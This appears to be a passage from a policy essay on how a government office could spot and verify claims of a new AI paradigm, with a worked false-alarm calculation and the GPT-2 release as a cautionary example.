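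A small firm with a new paradigm may seek publicity, which would help governments notice it, but many firms with nothing important to show also seek publicity. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, published a brain-inspired model with only 27 million weights. It reported a score of 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, ahead of some much larger LLMs. In August ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, measured 32 per cent on its hidden set. It also found that the new architecture contributed little and that most of the gain came from repeatedly refining each answer. ARC Prize's small team had checked an apparently revolutionary claim in less than two months. A safety institute could also test developers' claims for free, and would get to know many unusual developers by doing so.

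In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander predicts that if LLMs ever stop improving, there will be a few months of confusion while the leading laboratories try out proposals they already have. If he is right, the winning idea will probably exist before the stall begins, and a government office with a good list of candidates would have a head start. He also thinks that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, so a stall would be a reason for governments to look harder.

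AI systems that search for new methods could leave governments much less time to act. Suppose researchers need two years to get from a first result to a dangerous system, and the detection chain takes nine months. The government then has 15 months to spare. If AI agents make the research eight times as fast, it takes three months, and the government acts six months late. Caputo wants regulators to monitor algorithmic innovation directly, but they can do this only if companies tell them about it, since there might be no paper or new employee to notice.

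The same coding agents could help governments watch for a new paradigm. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. A government office with good agents could repeat the main experiment of any small paper that claimed an enormous gain. It could check hundreds of papers a year instead of a dozen, though its engineers would still have to judge the surprising results.

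### False alarms

All the figures in this example are invented. An office sees 200 claims of a new paradigm each year, and one in 1,000 is genuine, so a genuine one appears about every five years. A first reading flags 90 per cent of the genuine claims and 5 per cent of the others. The chance that a flagged claim is genuine is

P = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of all claims that are genuine, s the share of genuine claims that the reader flags, and f the share of other claims that she flags. This gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8 per cent. A careful reader would therefore be wrong about 98 per cent of the claims she flagged.

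| | After the first reading | After repeating the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | About 10 a year | One every 18 months |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 1.8% | 24% |
| Genuine paradigms missed | 10% | 19% |

The second column assumes that engineers repeat the main experiment of every flagged claim. Their checks have the same error rates as the first reading, but the errors are independent. If each check costs £200,000, the office spends about £2 million a year, or some £12.5 million for each genuine paradigm it finds. That is about the cost of adapting the chemical-weapons evaluation to the planner in the earlier illustration. If the office instead flagged 95 per cent of genuine claims and 20 per cent of the rest, it would miss 14.5 per cent of genuine claims instead of 19, but would need 40 checks a year instead of ten.

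The improvement from 1.8 to 24 per cent depends on the errors in the two checks being independent. If LLM specialists do both checks, the second will mostly confirm the mistakes of the first, which is another reason to employ some people with a different background.

False alarms also make people less likely to trust later warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and many researchers accused it of hype. OpenAI released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. An official who had demanded a taskforce over GPT-2 would have looked alarmist by the end of the year, and ministers might have been slower to listen to her about GPT-3 in May 2020.

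Governments should therefore match their response to the strength of the evidence. A 24 per cent chance would easily justify sending two engineers to visit the firm and offering it a free test, but hardly a restriction on anyone's research.
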